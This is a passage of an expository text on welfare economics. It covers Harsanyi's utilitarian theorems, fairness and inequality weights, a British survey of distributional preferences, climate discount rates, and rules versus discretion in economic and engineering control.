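Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. Suppose A and B each have a utility of 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. The pair (a, b) denotes an outcome that gives A a utility of a and B a utility of b. Society's utility, W, is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). The next step is to compare two tosses.

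| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | (a, b) | (0, 0) |
| Separately | (a, 0) | (0, b) |

Both tosses give A an even chance of a or 0, and B an even chance of b or 0. A and B are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too. Society values a toss at the average of its two results, so

W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b)

By the definition of A's utility, A is also indifferent between (a, 0) for certain and a gamble that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. B gets 0 either way. Society must therefore be indifferent as well, which makes W(a, 0) equal to a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to B, so

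W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1)

A's weight is W(1, 0), the value society gives to A having the best outcome while B has the worst. The proof does not determine this value, which could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9.

The proof assumes that any outcome for A could occur with any outcome for B, but a crowded power line may rule out some combinations. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless, because an ethical theory can consider situations that are merely possible.

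The theorem rules out some attractive alternatives to adding utilities. Suppose one coin toss gives A and B utilities of (1, 1) or (0, 0), and another gives them (1, 0) or (0, 1). A and B are each indifferent between the tosses, but someone who follows maximin, scoring each result by its worst-off person, prefers the first because it has an even chance of leaving nobody at 0. A supporter of maximin therefore has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

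The assumption about unanimous preferences is doubtful when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose farmers C and D can sign a contract that changes C's utility by +20 in a wet summer and −25 in a dry one, and D's by −25 in a wet summer and +20 in a dry one. C thinks a wet summer is 60 per cent likely, and D thinks a dry one is 60 per cent likely. Each expects to gain 2 units on average, so both want to sign, although the contract would reduce their combined utility by 5 units whatever the weather.

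The farmers agree on the contract only because they disagree about the weather, which Mongin and Pivato call "spurious unanimity". When people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, Harsanyi's assumptions generally cannot all be met. An authority with a good forecast seems justified in disregarding the farmers' agreement when it decides what is best for them, though it might still let them sign the contract.

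In 1955 Harsanyi recognised that different observers could choose different weights. He later proposed rescaling people's utilities until all the weights were equal. This is always possible because the units are arbitrary, but for the same reason it doesn't show that people count equally.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead add an impartiality requirement, which says that an outcome would be just as good if A and B swapped their levels of well-being. Suppose A's best and worst outcomes are exactly as good for A as B's are for B. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, and each person's weight is 0.5. This is a reasonable argument for equal weights, but it depends on comparing A's well-being with B's and on a moral premise that is not part of the theorem.

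### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights uses the earlier thought experiment about not knowing who in society one will be. In its mature form, an observer has an equal chance of being anyone, and would take on that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. The observer might compare being A under one plan with being B under another. If certain to be A, the observer ranks the plans as A does. If the observer also obeys expected utility theory, they rank plans by the average of everyone's utility, which gives each of n people a weight of 1/n.

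An observer with an equal chance of living A's life or B's still needs a way to compare the two lives. In the solar example, the observer prefers (10, 1) to (6, 3) if a unit is worth the same in either life, but prefers (6, 3) if a unit is worth three times as much in B's.

Critics have also questioned the probabilities. Harsanyi relied on an old principle that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. Rawls rejected this use of the principle, and some later economists let each observer form their own probabilities, so different observers may reach different weights. Even with equal probabilities, observers may differ in how much risk they will accept.

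People may also be unable to take on another person's preferences so completely. Mongin and Pivato suggest that Alice could imagine having some of Cleopatra's preferences, but presumably not all of them. If she gave up all of her own, it would be unclear who was making the judgement.

A defender of the equal chances could say that they express a belief that everyone matters equally. Mongin and Pivato think this defeats the purpose, since Harsanyi wanted the observer's ignorance to replace as many ethical assumptions as possible. They are right about what Harsanyi wanted, but the weights may be just as good if they rest openly on a moral belief that most people share.

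### A coin toss for a kidney

The economist Peter Diamond argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) that adding utilities ignores the value of a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with one donated kidney and two patients whose need, expected benefit and waiting time are equal. Suppose the kidney gives either patient a utility of 1, and going without gives 0.

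| Decision | Utilities if heads | Utilities if tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Name the first patient | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Total utility is the same either way, so a planner who adds utilities is indifferent. Most people would think tossing the coin is better, because it gives the second patient a chance.

Replacing the sum with another rule may not help. Maximin is also indifferent, because one patient ends up with 0 in every case. Bradley and Stefánsson trace the problem to a principle called state dominance, under which two options are equally good if their results are equally good however the world turns out. Any rule that satisfies this principle and counts it as equally good for either patient to get the kidney must be indifferent between tossing a coin and choosing a patient outright.

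Harsanyi replied that planners should meet the same standards of rationality as everyone else. Sen objected that this assumes what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already taken place, in which anyone might have turned out to be either patient. But this argument would equally excuse a hospital that always chose the patient with blue eyes, since anyone might have been born with blue eyes.

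The philosopher John Broome gives a better reply by counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the result. Suppose losing after a fair toss leaves a patient with 0.1 instead of 0, because the hospital has treated them fairly. Tossing the coin then scores 1.1 and naming a patient scores 1. This also explains why the hospital should not toss again after the coin has landed, since the loser has already had a fair chance.

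Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but point out that someone still has to say how to describe the results and whether that can be done without contradiction. Welfarism also faces a problem if the loser feels no better for having had a chance, because if the hospital still adds 0.1, it is counting something other than the patient's own utility.

Another possibility is that people value chances in their own right. If an even chance of a kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, tossing the coin is worth 1.2 in total. The planner can still add up the utilities, but the patients no longer obey expected utility theory, which would value the chance at 0.5. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the most commonly defended alternatives to that theory favour the coin toss only under rather special assumptions, and they prefer a theory in which chances are among the things people can care about.

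### Whether utilities from gambles measure well-being

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, raised a different objection. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent choices between gambles and may not measure well-being.

Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100, and two people, A and B, would each be indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. The square root of well-being fits this attitude, because the square roots of 0 and 100 average 5, which is the square root of 25. If the controller adds these utilities, it rates 25 for each person as equal to 100 for A and 0 for B, since both score 10, even though total well-being is 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. The controller is giving priority to people who are badly off, which philosophers call prioritarianism.

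Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but consider the theorem important because it connects attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If it is good for people to be cautious with their own well-being, society should give priority to the worse off. If an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing it all is as good for you as keeping what you have, society should simply add up everyone's well-being. Broome finds the second condition implausible at first sight.

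In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" already had a precise scale. A cubic box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. Greaves thinks that earlier utilitarians' talk of well-being was similarly indeterminate, and that Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make it precise.

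This may clear Harsanyi of misusing the word "utilitarian", but it doesn't help a council that already measures well-being in some other way, such as life-satisfaction scores. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify adding those scores unless equal differences in score also matter equally when people choose between gambles.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Economists often express a concern for inequality with the function

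W = sum of u^(1 − e) / (1 − e)

Here u is each person's well-being, which must be positive, and e is inequality aversion, which is zero or more. When e is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists add the logarithms of well-being instead. One more unit of well-being for a person at level u is worth u^(−e), so when e is above zero, the weight on a person's gain falls as that person becomes better off.

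Suppose a council can choose between a plan that leaves two people at well-being levels of 10 and 40 and a plan that leaves both at 20. The equality equivalent of (10, 40) is the level that, if both people had it, would be just as good overall as one having 10 and the other 40.

| e | Value of a unit at 10, compared with one at 40 | Equality equivalent of (10, 40) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
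| 0 | 1 | 25 | (10, 40) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22.5 | (10, 40) |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | Tie |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | (20, 20) |
| Very large | Very large | Just over 10 | (20, 20) |

When e is 0, only the total matters, so (10, 40), with 50, ranks above (20, 20), with 40. When e is 1, the plans tie because 10 × 40 and 20 × 20 are both 400. As e increases further, the ranking approaches maximin. A council that prefers (10, 40) accepts a loss of 10 units for one person in return for a gain of 20 for the other, and e determines how large the gain must be to justify the loss.

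The function needs a scale with a meaningful zero. If the council measured the same lives on a scale that started 10 units lower, the levels would become (20, 50) and (30, 30). At e = 1 the first plan would then win, because the product of its levels is 1,000 and the product of the second plan's is 900.

Inequality aversion can also conflict with what everyone wants. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which a fair coin toss determines who gets which level of well-being.

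| Plan | Possible results | Each person's average | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | (9, 81) or (81, 9) | **45** | 12 |
| N | (25, 64) or (64, 25) | 44.5 | **13** |

If both people want the highest average well-being for themselves, both prefer M. But a council with an e of 0.5 ranks results by the sum of the square roots of each person's well-being, so it chooses N. The conflict arises because the council is more averse to inequality than the two people are to risk. If the two people judged gambles by the square root of well-being, they would prefer N too.

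The council could respect their wishes by applying the function to their averages instead of to the final results. It would then choose M, but it would no longer obey expected utility theory and would have to defend a plan that is certain to leave somebody at 9. Mongin and Pivato report that the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico would judge the final results, and that applied work uses both approaches.

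### A survey of the British public

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, tried to find out how much priority the British public would give to people who are less satisfied with their lives. YouGov surveyed 2,068 adults for them between 14 and 19 August 2025. Respondents first rated their own satisfaction from 0 to 10 and read how others in the country had answered. They then rated, from 0 to 100, the importance of helping someone move up by one point from each starting level between 3 and 9. The survey fixed the importance of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100.

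| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina estimate that these answers correspond to an e of 0.48, which is close to adding the square roots of everyone's satisfaction. In their example, two policies cost the same, but one raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and the other raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Counting every point equally favours the second policy, but the public's weights favour the first by 100,000 to 75,000.

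Respondents differed considerably.

| Group | e | Compared with | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own satisfaction is 7 | 0.53 | Own satisfaction is 10 | 0.14 |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 0.55 | Aged 55 or over | 0.36 |
| Men | 0.49 | Women | 0.38 |
| Gives money to charity | 0.49 | Does not | 0.36 |
| Household income of £60,000 or more | 0.54 | Under £20,000 | 0.44 |
| Questions made complete sense | 0.61 | Made no sense at all | −0.10 |

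Some of these differences depend on the statistical method. The headline figure is based on the median answer. Using averages instead gives 0.62, and the difference between age groups nearly disappears.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because 21 per cent of respondents said the questions made no sense to them. People who struggled tended to give every step the same importance, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Layard and Oparina therefore think that 0.48 may be too low. But leaving these people out would change whose values the survey represents, since respondents with more education found the questions clearer.

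Other features of the survey could push the estimate up. Respondents were told that people who score 4 or less are "often considered to be in distress or misery", which invites sympathy for them. Respondents could not rate a higher step above 100, so anyone who thought it more important to help people who were already satisfied could not fully express this. About 1 in 20 people score 4 or less, according to the survey, but 20 per cent of its respondents did, and less satisfied people generally gave more priority to those at the bottom.

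It is also unclear what the weights measure. A respondent may have given a low score to the step from 9 to 10 because they thought it was a smaller improvement than the step from 2 to 3, not because they gave less priority to people who are well off. Layard and Oparina assume the steps are equal and cite evidence for this. Their estimate also depends on where the scale starts. A curve through the median answers at 3 and 9 gives an e of 0.48, but if the scale ran from 1 to 11, the same answers would give about 0.58.

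Layard and Oparina compare their results with a 2026 study in which Crispin Cooper and colleagues offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth about 2 to 13 in that study and more than 50 in the YouGov survey. The gamble results correspond to an e of very roughly 2 or 3 in the formula above.

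This difference could reverse a decision. Suppose one plan leaves two people at satisfaction levels of 2 and 8, while another leaves both at 4. The plans tie when e is 1, as in the earlier example, so the YouGov estimate, which is below 1, favours the unequal plan, and the results from gambles, which are above 1, favour the equal one. Sen and Weymark's objection may explain part of the gap, since people's attitudes to gambles need not match how they would weigh gains to different people. But estimates from research on income inequality also vary widely with how researchers ask the question.

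### Whether a survey can justify a weight

Layard and Oparina call the choice of weights an ethical question with "no scientific answer", but describe their results as "ethically grounded distributional weights". Their survey is evidence of what people think the weights should be. To conclude that the government should use those weights, one must also accept that public opinion should decide the question.

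There is a good case for using the public's value of e where officials would otherwise choose their own. Someone has to choose a value, and adding satisfaction scores without weights amounts to choosing zero. An official who uses the public's figure can at least explain where it came from. Voters can also dispute that figure, whereas they may never notice an official's own choice.

However, most people would not accept every weight a survey might produce. If the public said that the well-being of immigrants should count half as much as everyone else's, many of those who welcome an e of 0.48 would refuse to use the result, so they must believe that some popular weights are wrong. Layard and Oparina did not ask the public this kind of question. They assumed that a welfare function should treat people alike, and asked only how the weight should vary with a person's satisfaction.

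Layard and Oparina combined the survey answers by taking the median, for what they call "ethical and political reasons", including the idea that the median voter's view should be decisive. Using the average would give more influence to people with extreme views. Choosing between the two again requires a further rule, and the survey does not show which one the public would prefer.

A survey is most useful when the decision doesn't depend on the exact value of e. In the example with 1,000 and 1,500 people, the formula favours helping the less satisfied group whenever e is above about 0.3. Both studies support this choice, as do most of the groups in the YouGov survey. For the choice between (2, 8) and (4, 4), the evidence is too divided to settle the question, even for someone willing to let the public decide. The government would do better to show the result for several values of e and take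 responsibility for choosing one.

### Grounds for unequal weights

Inequality aversion weights people only by their level, so two people at the same level count equally. Some systems also weight people by who they are or what they have done. Hall and colleagues regard equal treatment of people at the same level as optional in control design, and say it may not suit systems where some users already have priority. They ask which inequalities a designer can justify, but leave the question open.

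Farmers C and D illustrate how much the basis for choosing weights matters. They share 90 hours of canal water under the weighted Nash product, which divides it in proportion to their weights. The weights below are invented.

| Ground for the weights | Weights of C and D | Hours for C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Same for each farm | 1 and 1 | 45 and 45 |
| Water rights owned | 2 and 1 | 60 and 30 |
| Money paid towards the canal | 4 and 1 | 72 and 18 |
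| People living on the farm | 2 and 4 | 30 and 60 |
| Need, as judged by the board | 1 and 5 | 15 and 75 |

Need has perhaps the widest appeal, but it is easy to count twice. When B was paying off a loan on the solar panels, a unit of power was worth three times as much to B as to A. If the operator has already included this in B's utility and then gives B a weight of 3 because of the loan, a unit for B counts nine times as much as a unit for A. The operator should add a weight for need only if it thinks B has a stronger claim to the same gain in utility, for instance because B is worse off overall. Inequality aversion may already account for B being worse off.

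The case for weighting people by ownership is that they bought land and planted orchards expecting a certain amount of water. Ignoring their rights would break that expectation and make others reluctant to invest. This argument is stronger when owners paid a fair price than when their grandparents took the water first. It also supports compensating owners for a change, which can be done without giving them more weight forever.

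People who contribute to a system may deserve more from it, or may need a reward to keep contributing. The need for a reward is a prediction about behaviour, so it belongs in the controller's predictive model. If nobody will repair the canal unless contributors get more water, there is a reason to give them more even when everyone has equal weight. Extra weight is necessary only if contributors deserve more regardless of the effects. It is harder to argue that C deserves more than D when C paid four times as much because C was richer.

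Weighting by the number of people represented is different, because it can be a way of treating individuals equally. Suppose ten farms with one household each share a river with a town of 400 households. If the town and each farm have a weight of 1, a farming household counts 400 times as much as a household in the town. Harsanyi's impartial observer would object, since they would be 40 times as likely to live in the town as on a farm.

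Counting participants instead of people also rewards anyone who can create more participants. If each farm has the same weight, C can register half the land in a cousin's name and raise the family's share from 45 hours to 60.

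## Future effects, delegation and people who anticipate the controller

The canal board that shares 90 hours of water between farmers C and D will have to share it again next summer. When decisions repeat, the board must compare gains in different years, and it can compensate a farmer later for a loss this year. The farmers also learn how the board behaves and plan accordingly.

### What goes into a discount rate

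The discount rate, which had such a large effect on the cost of carbon, combines three numbers. Economists usually write it with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's work on national saving in 1928:

discount rate = δ + η × growth

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which the weight on people's well-being falls each year just because it comes later. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. η (eta) describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, the value of an extra pound is divided by 2 to the power of η, so η adjusts for differences in wealth between generations as the power of 1.3 did between rich and poor residents in the noise barrier example.

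The formula can also give a negative rate. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, an η of 2 and a δ of 0.1 per cent would make the rate −1.9 per cent. A loss of £1 million in a century would then count as about £6.8 million today, because it would fall on poorer people.

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used a discount rate of about 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus has used values that give 5.5 per cent. The table shows how changing one number at a time leads from Stern's rate to Nordhaus's.

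| Step | δ | η | Growth | Rate | £1 million in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| More pure time preference | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | £63,000 |
| Higher η as well | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | £18,000 |
| Faster growth as well (Nordhaus) | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4,700 |

Growth is a forecast, and later evidence can show that it was wrong. Pure time preference is an ethical choice, apart from any allowance for the chance that nobody will be alive. η is a mixture, since it depends both on how much less an extra pound does for richer people and on how much priority the worse off should get. (The sizes of the last two steps depend on their order, because η and growth multiply each other.)

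### Stern against Nordhaus

Stern held that only the possibility of extinction justifies a δ above zero. A δ of 0.1 per cent amounts to roughly a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out within a century. Dasgupta (2006) agreed that society should not discount future generations' well-being simply because they come later, but treated η as a separate ethical choice. Someone with no pure time preference can still discount future consumption heavily if they expect growth and choose a high η.

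In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) argued that Stern's call for immediate deep cuts in emissions depended decisively on the near-zero δ. He imagined scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.01 per cent of output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that Stern's assumptions would justify spending about $7 trillion today, or 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, to remove it, a result he called "completely absurd".

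A simpler calculation with a constant population gives about 8 per cent, and raising δ from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent cuts this to less than 0.04 per cent. This is because, at the lower rate, the endless losses after 2200 count for as much as about 820 years of the same percentage loss starting now.

Nordhaus took from the economist Tjalling Koopmans the advice to look at what a discount rate implies before accepting it. That is good advice, but it also gives a reason to doubt high rates. At 5.5 per cent a year, preventing a loss of £1 million in 200 years is worth only about £22 today. This seems less shocking if growth of 2 per cent a year will make people fifty times richer by then, but few people would be confident of that.

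His other argument is that an analyst who wants a model to match the real economy cannot choose δ and η separately. The return on capital and the growth of consumption are both observable. If the return is 5.5 per cent and growth is 2 per cent, an η of 1 requires a δ of 3.5 per cent, an η of 2 requires 1.5 per cent, and an η of 3 requires −0.5 per cent.

Matching the market makes sense when a project competes with other investments. Investing £4,700 at 5.5 per cent yields about £1 million after a century, which would compensate the people who suffer the loss. Spending £249,000 on prevention would do less for those people than investing the same money for them. But somebody has to maintain the fund for a hundred years and pay it to the right people. If nobody does, the market return mainly reflects what today's savers and borrowers will accept, since future people take no part in that market.

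Nordhaus himself listed other ethical positions, so rejecting Stern's ethics does not lead directly to Nordhaus's discount rate. One position would require each generation to leave at least as much capital as it inherited, counting nature and knowledge as well as machines. Another would have society do the most for the poorest generation, which would mean consuming much more now if later generations will be richer. A third would have society prepare for the worst path by stockpiling vaccines and grain.

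### Who sets the rate

Stern set δ by ethical argument, and Nordhaus wanted the rate to fit what people do in markets. Beckerman and Hepburn, in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complained that Stern had ignored agent-relative ethics, which holds that people's duties depend partly on their relationships to others. On this view, a person may care more about a grandchild than about a stranger born in 2300. They trace the idea to Hume and think it is probably close to public attitudes around the world.

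This is a serious alternative to treating all generations alike, but public attitudes are a questionable basis for it, because the people who would lose most from a high discount rate cannot be surveyed. Agent-relative ethics also makes long plans unstable. Suppose each generation gives itself a weight of 2 and every later generation a weight of 1. People today will want their children and grandchildren to share a forest equally, but the children will give themselves twice as much weight as the grandchildren.

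Experts agree more on the discount rate than on the reasons for it. For a study published in 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts. Over three-quarters found a rate of 2 per cent acceptable, although most did not simply apply Ramsey's formula. Philosophers' answers to a later survey implied similar climate policies, but for different reasons. At 2 per cent, the £1 million loss is worth about £138,000 today.

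Government discount rates have differed more widely. The British Treasury used Ramsey's formula to derive its 3.5 per cent rate, introduced in 2003, and applies lower rates to effects more than thirty years away. In the United States, the White House budget office set two rates in 2003: 3 per cent, based on returns to savers, and 7 per cent, based on returns to private capital. At 7 per cent, the present value of the loss is about £1,150. The office moved to 2 per cent in 2023, but in 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance.

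### When the horizon is the next election

A controller may also ignore effects after a certain date. Bray, who suggested asking politicians to score their priorities from 0 to 10, asked whether the British economy would go through cycles if the government looked no further than the latest possible date of the next election, but he left the question for later research. The prime minister could then choose any election date within five years, as is again the case today.

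A simple example suggests that it could. Suppose a burst of spending raises the government's score by 3 in the first year and lowers it by 2 in each of the next two, for a total of −1.

| Years left before the election | Effects that the government counts | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 3, −2, −2 | −1 | Don't spend |
| Two | 3, −2 | 1 | Spend |
| One | 3 | 3 | Spend |

The government holds back early in its term and spends near the end, and whoever wins the election has to pay for it. This happens even if ministers put no extra weight on the present and hold the same values throughout. A prime minister who can choose the election date can also spend first and call the election before the bad years arrive.

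Engineers deal with the same problem by adding a term for the state of the system at the end of the plan. Without this term, a reservoir operator with a one-year horizon would have no reason to leave any water at the end of the year. For a government, the term would have to cover debt, worn-out pipes and rising prices, and ministers may not want to include it. Voters can supply part of it if they notice problems such as worn-out pipes.

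Members of Parliament complained in 1974 that the Treasury gave too much weight to short-term considerations. Budd, in *The Debate on Fine-Tuning*, counted five major packages of tax and spending measures between the spring budgets of 1973 and 1975. But he doubted that the main disagreement was about objectives. Giving more weight to the future would mean fewer interventions only if the economy tended to recover by itself, and whether it does is a factual question.

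### Equal chances and equal results

Repetition makes more kinds of fairness possible. In the kidney example, a coin toss gave two patients equal prospects but unequal results. If the hospital had a second kidney a month later, it could also give both patients equal results, provided the loser could wait.

Hall and colleagues use a small example to separate these ideas. A controller must twice assign an unpleasant task to A, B or both. Anyone who does it alone bears a cost of 10, and if they split it, each bears 8. The controller's objective is to keep the largest cost low, using either average or actual costs, for each round or for both rounds together. The table shows the cost under each approach, and the lowest figure in each column is best.

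| Plan | Average costs, round by round | Actual costs, round by round | Average costs, both rounds | Actual costs, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | **16** | 16 | 16 |
| A does it, then B | 20 | 20 | **10** | **10** |
| Toss a coin each time | **10** | 20 | **10** | 15 |
| Toss once, then take turns | **10** | 20 | **10** | **10** |

Tossing a coin each round looks ideal by average costs, because each person's expected cost is 5 per round. But half the time the same person does the task twice and bears a cost of 20, which is why the last column averages 15. Judging actual costs round by round leads to splitting the task every time, which raises the two people's combined cost from 20 to 32. Tossing once and then taking turns does at least as well as any other plan in three of the four columns. Someone who only adds up everyone's costs does not have to choose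 between the columns, because the total is the same whether they add or average first.

Feedback lets the controller record what each person has lost so far and favour those who have lost out next time, even when the losses came from unpredicted bad luck. Hall and colleagues simulate a bus company that divides four spare buses between a city centre and a suburb each day for a week. Planning for equal average benefits works well in a typical week but leaves a large gap between the two areas' benefits if the centre is busy every day. A controller that tracks the benefits so far closes much of this gap.

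Even with a running total, some losses cannot be compensated. If C's orchard dies in July, extra water in September will not bring it back. The board must also decide how long past allocations should count. Hall and colleagues suggest that an allocation from ten years ago perhaps should not affect today's, but a family that lost its orchard to that allocation might disagree. If the family has sold the farm, compensation would go to the new owner, who did not bear the loss.

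### What three control methods can guarantee

Hall and colleagues examine three methods for building such rules into automatic controllers, and their guarantees are narrower than the word "fair" suggests.

Feedback optimisation measures results and keeps adjusting the controls to improve the objective. Suppose a server sends video to three people over a wireless channel, and one has a poor signal. A controller that protects the worst-off viewer gives that person more transmitting power, without needing to know why the signal is poor. Under suitable conditions, this method can guarantee that the system settles at the best outcome under its objective, but it does not ensure that the adjustment is fair or compensate anyone for losses along the way. If conditions keep changing, the same people may keep bearing those losses.

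Stochastic optimal control chooses a policy using known probabilities of future events. It can optimise the objective in any of the table's four columns, so its guarantee depends on which one the designer picked. A controller that aims for equal actual results over the whole period generally needs a record of past costs. If the probabilities are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds for the real system.

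Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and then plans again. If the objective adds up a social cost for each moment and every plan ends at the best steady state, the long-run average is provably at least as good as staying at that state. Under further technical conditions, the system also settles there. No comparable guarantee exists when the objective concerns each person's total over time, which allows a person's losses at one time to be compensated at another.

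The missing guarantee matters in practice. Hall and colleagues simulate a grid on which the controller protects the household with the largest cost. Its plan gives one household no grid energy in the first few hours and makes up for it later. But the controller carries out only the first hour and then makes a new plan, which may again begin by giving that household nothing. Even if every plan is fair, the household could in principle wait for ever.

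When a line's capacity is cut, the plan meant to protect the worst-off spreads the burden over all the households. But the controller's resulting actions burden the worst-affected household more than minimising the sum of costs would have, and total cost is 13 per cent higher.

### Plans that people see coming

Households on a grid mostly take the controller's plans as given, but people who can predict a controller may change what they do. Choosing the best action at each moment can then lead to a poor outcome, even if the controller is well informed and its objective is agreed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, dams are worth building to protect them. If people expect the government to do what is best at the time, they build the houses, and the government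 builds the dams. They would live elsewhere if they believed the government would never build dams.

Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, the best policy is to let every firm make it, but a government that always allowed this would soon have fewer inventions. The canal board faces it too. If it always gives extra water to whoever suffered most last summer, farmers have less reason to line their ditches.

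The best-known case concerns inflation. In the version that Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, sets out, a central bank dislikes inflation but would like output to be higher than its normal level. With slightly simpler symbols, its loss is

p² + k(y − g)²

Here p is inflation, y is how far output is above normal, g is how far above normal the bank would like it to be, and k is the weight on output. The bank may want extra output for a good reason, such as that taxes discourage people from working. Firms and workers set wages in advance using the inflation they expect, so only unexpected inflation raises output:

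y = p − expected p

Once wages are set, the bank takes expectations as given. Its loss is lowest where p + k(p − expected p − g) = 0, which gives

p = k(expected p + g) / (1 + k)

Suppose k is 0.5 and g is 2. If people expect no inflation, the bank's best choice is about 0.67 per cent inflation. People notice and expect 0.67 per cent next time, so the bank chooses a higher rate.

| Expected inflation | Inflation the bank chooses | Output above normal | Loss |
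|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 2.37 |
| 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The process stops when people expect exactly the inflation the bank will choose. Setting expected p equal to p in the formula gives p = kg, which is 1 per cent here. Output is back to normal, so society has inflation but no extra output, and the loss is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If the bank could make a binding promise of zero inflation, the loss would be 2.

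The bank cannot solve the problem by choosing zero inflation for one year. If people expect 1 per cent, zero inflation pushes output 1 per cent below normal and raises the loss to 4.5. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not come from greed or conflict. Choosing the best action at each moment fails because people form their expectations by predicting what the bank will choose, and by the time the bank acts, it can no longer change those expectations.

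Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory could not be applied to economic planning when people form rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts are not systematically wrong. Mathematics can still help a planner choose a policy by comparing whole rules and allowing for how people would respond to each, as Kydland and Prescott recommended. Their conclusion goes too far if it is taken to deny this. But their argument does rule out control methods that treat people like water in a reservoir, which does not respond to the operator's plans for next year.

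Concern for its reputation may be enough to make a central bank keep a promise of zero inflation. If the bank surprises people who expect zero inflation by creating some, its loss that year falls from 2 to 1.33. If people then never trust it again, its loss in every later year is 1 higher than if it had kept the promise. Keeping the promise is better as long as the bank gives each year's loss at least 0.4 times the weight of the previous year's. If people forgive the bank after a year, this ratio must be at least two-thirds.

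The election horizon does further damage here, because a government that knows it is in its last year has no future trust to protect. Fischer explains that in this simple model, any known final date undoes the arrangement. People expect a surprise in the last year, which removes the reason for restraint in the year before, and so on back to the start. He also notes that central banks in Germany, Japan and Switzerland kept inflation low while free to act as they chose, so policymakers can evidently sometimes resist the temptation.

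### Appointing someone with different objectives

A society could write its promise of low inflation into law, but no legislature can foresee every war or oil crisis, and a vague exception for emergencies invites abuse. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, instead proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

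In the example, society's k is 0.5. A banker with a k of 0.1 chooses inflation of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per cent, and people expect this. Using society's k, the loss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.04, almost as low as under the binding promise. Society therefore does better by its own objective when it delegates to a banker with a different objective than when it delegates to one who shares its own.

The disadvantage appears when an unexpected shock hits after people have set wages. Suppose the shock would otherwise lower output by 4 per cent. A banker with society's k of 0.5 raises inflation from 1 to 2.33 per cent, which limits the fall in output to 2.67 per cent. The banker with a k of 0.1 raises inflation only from 0.2 to 0.56 per cent, and output falls by 3.64 per cent. The table shows society's average loss if good and bad shocks of the same size are equally likely.

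| Who sets policy | No shocks | Shocks of 2% | Shocks of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with k = 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Banker with k = 0.1 | 2.04 | 3.73 | 8.78 |
| Banker with k = 0.2 | 2.16 | 3.66 | 8.16 |
| Banker with society's k of 0.5 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 8.33 |
| Binding promise that allows for shocks | **2.00** | **3.33** | **7.33** |

With large shocks, the banker with a k of 0.1 does worse than one who shares society's objective. Rogoff proved that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation. Here, a k of about 0.2 is better than either extreme when there are shocks.

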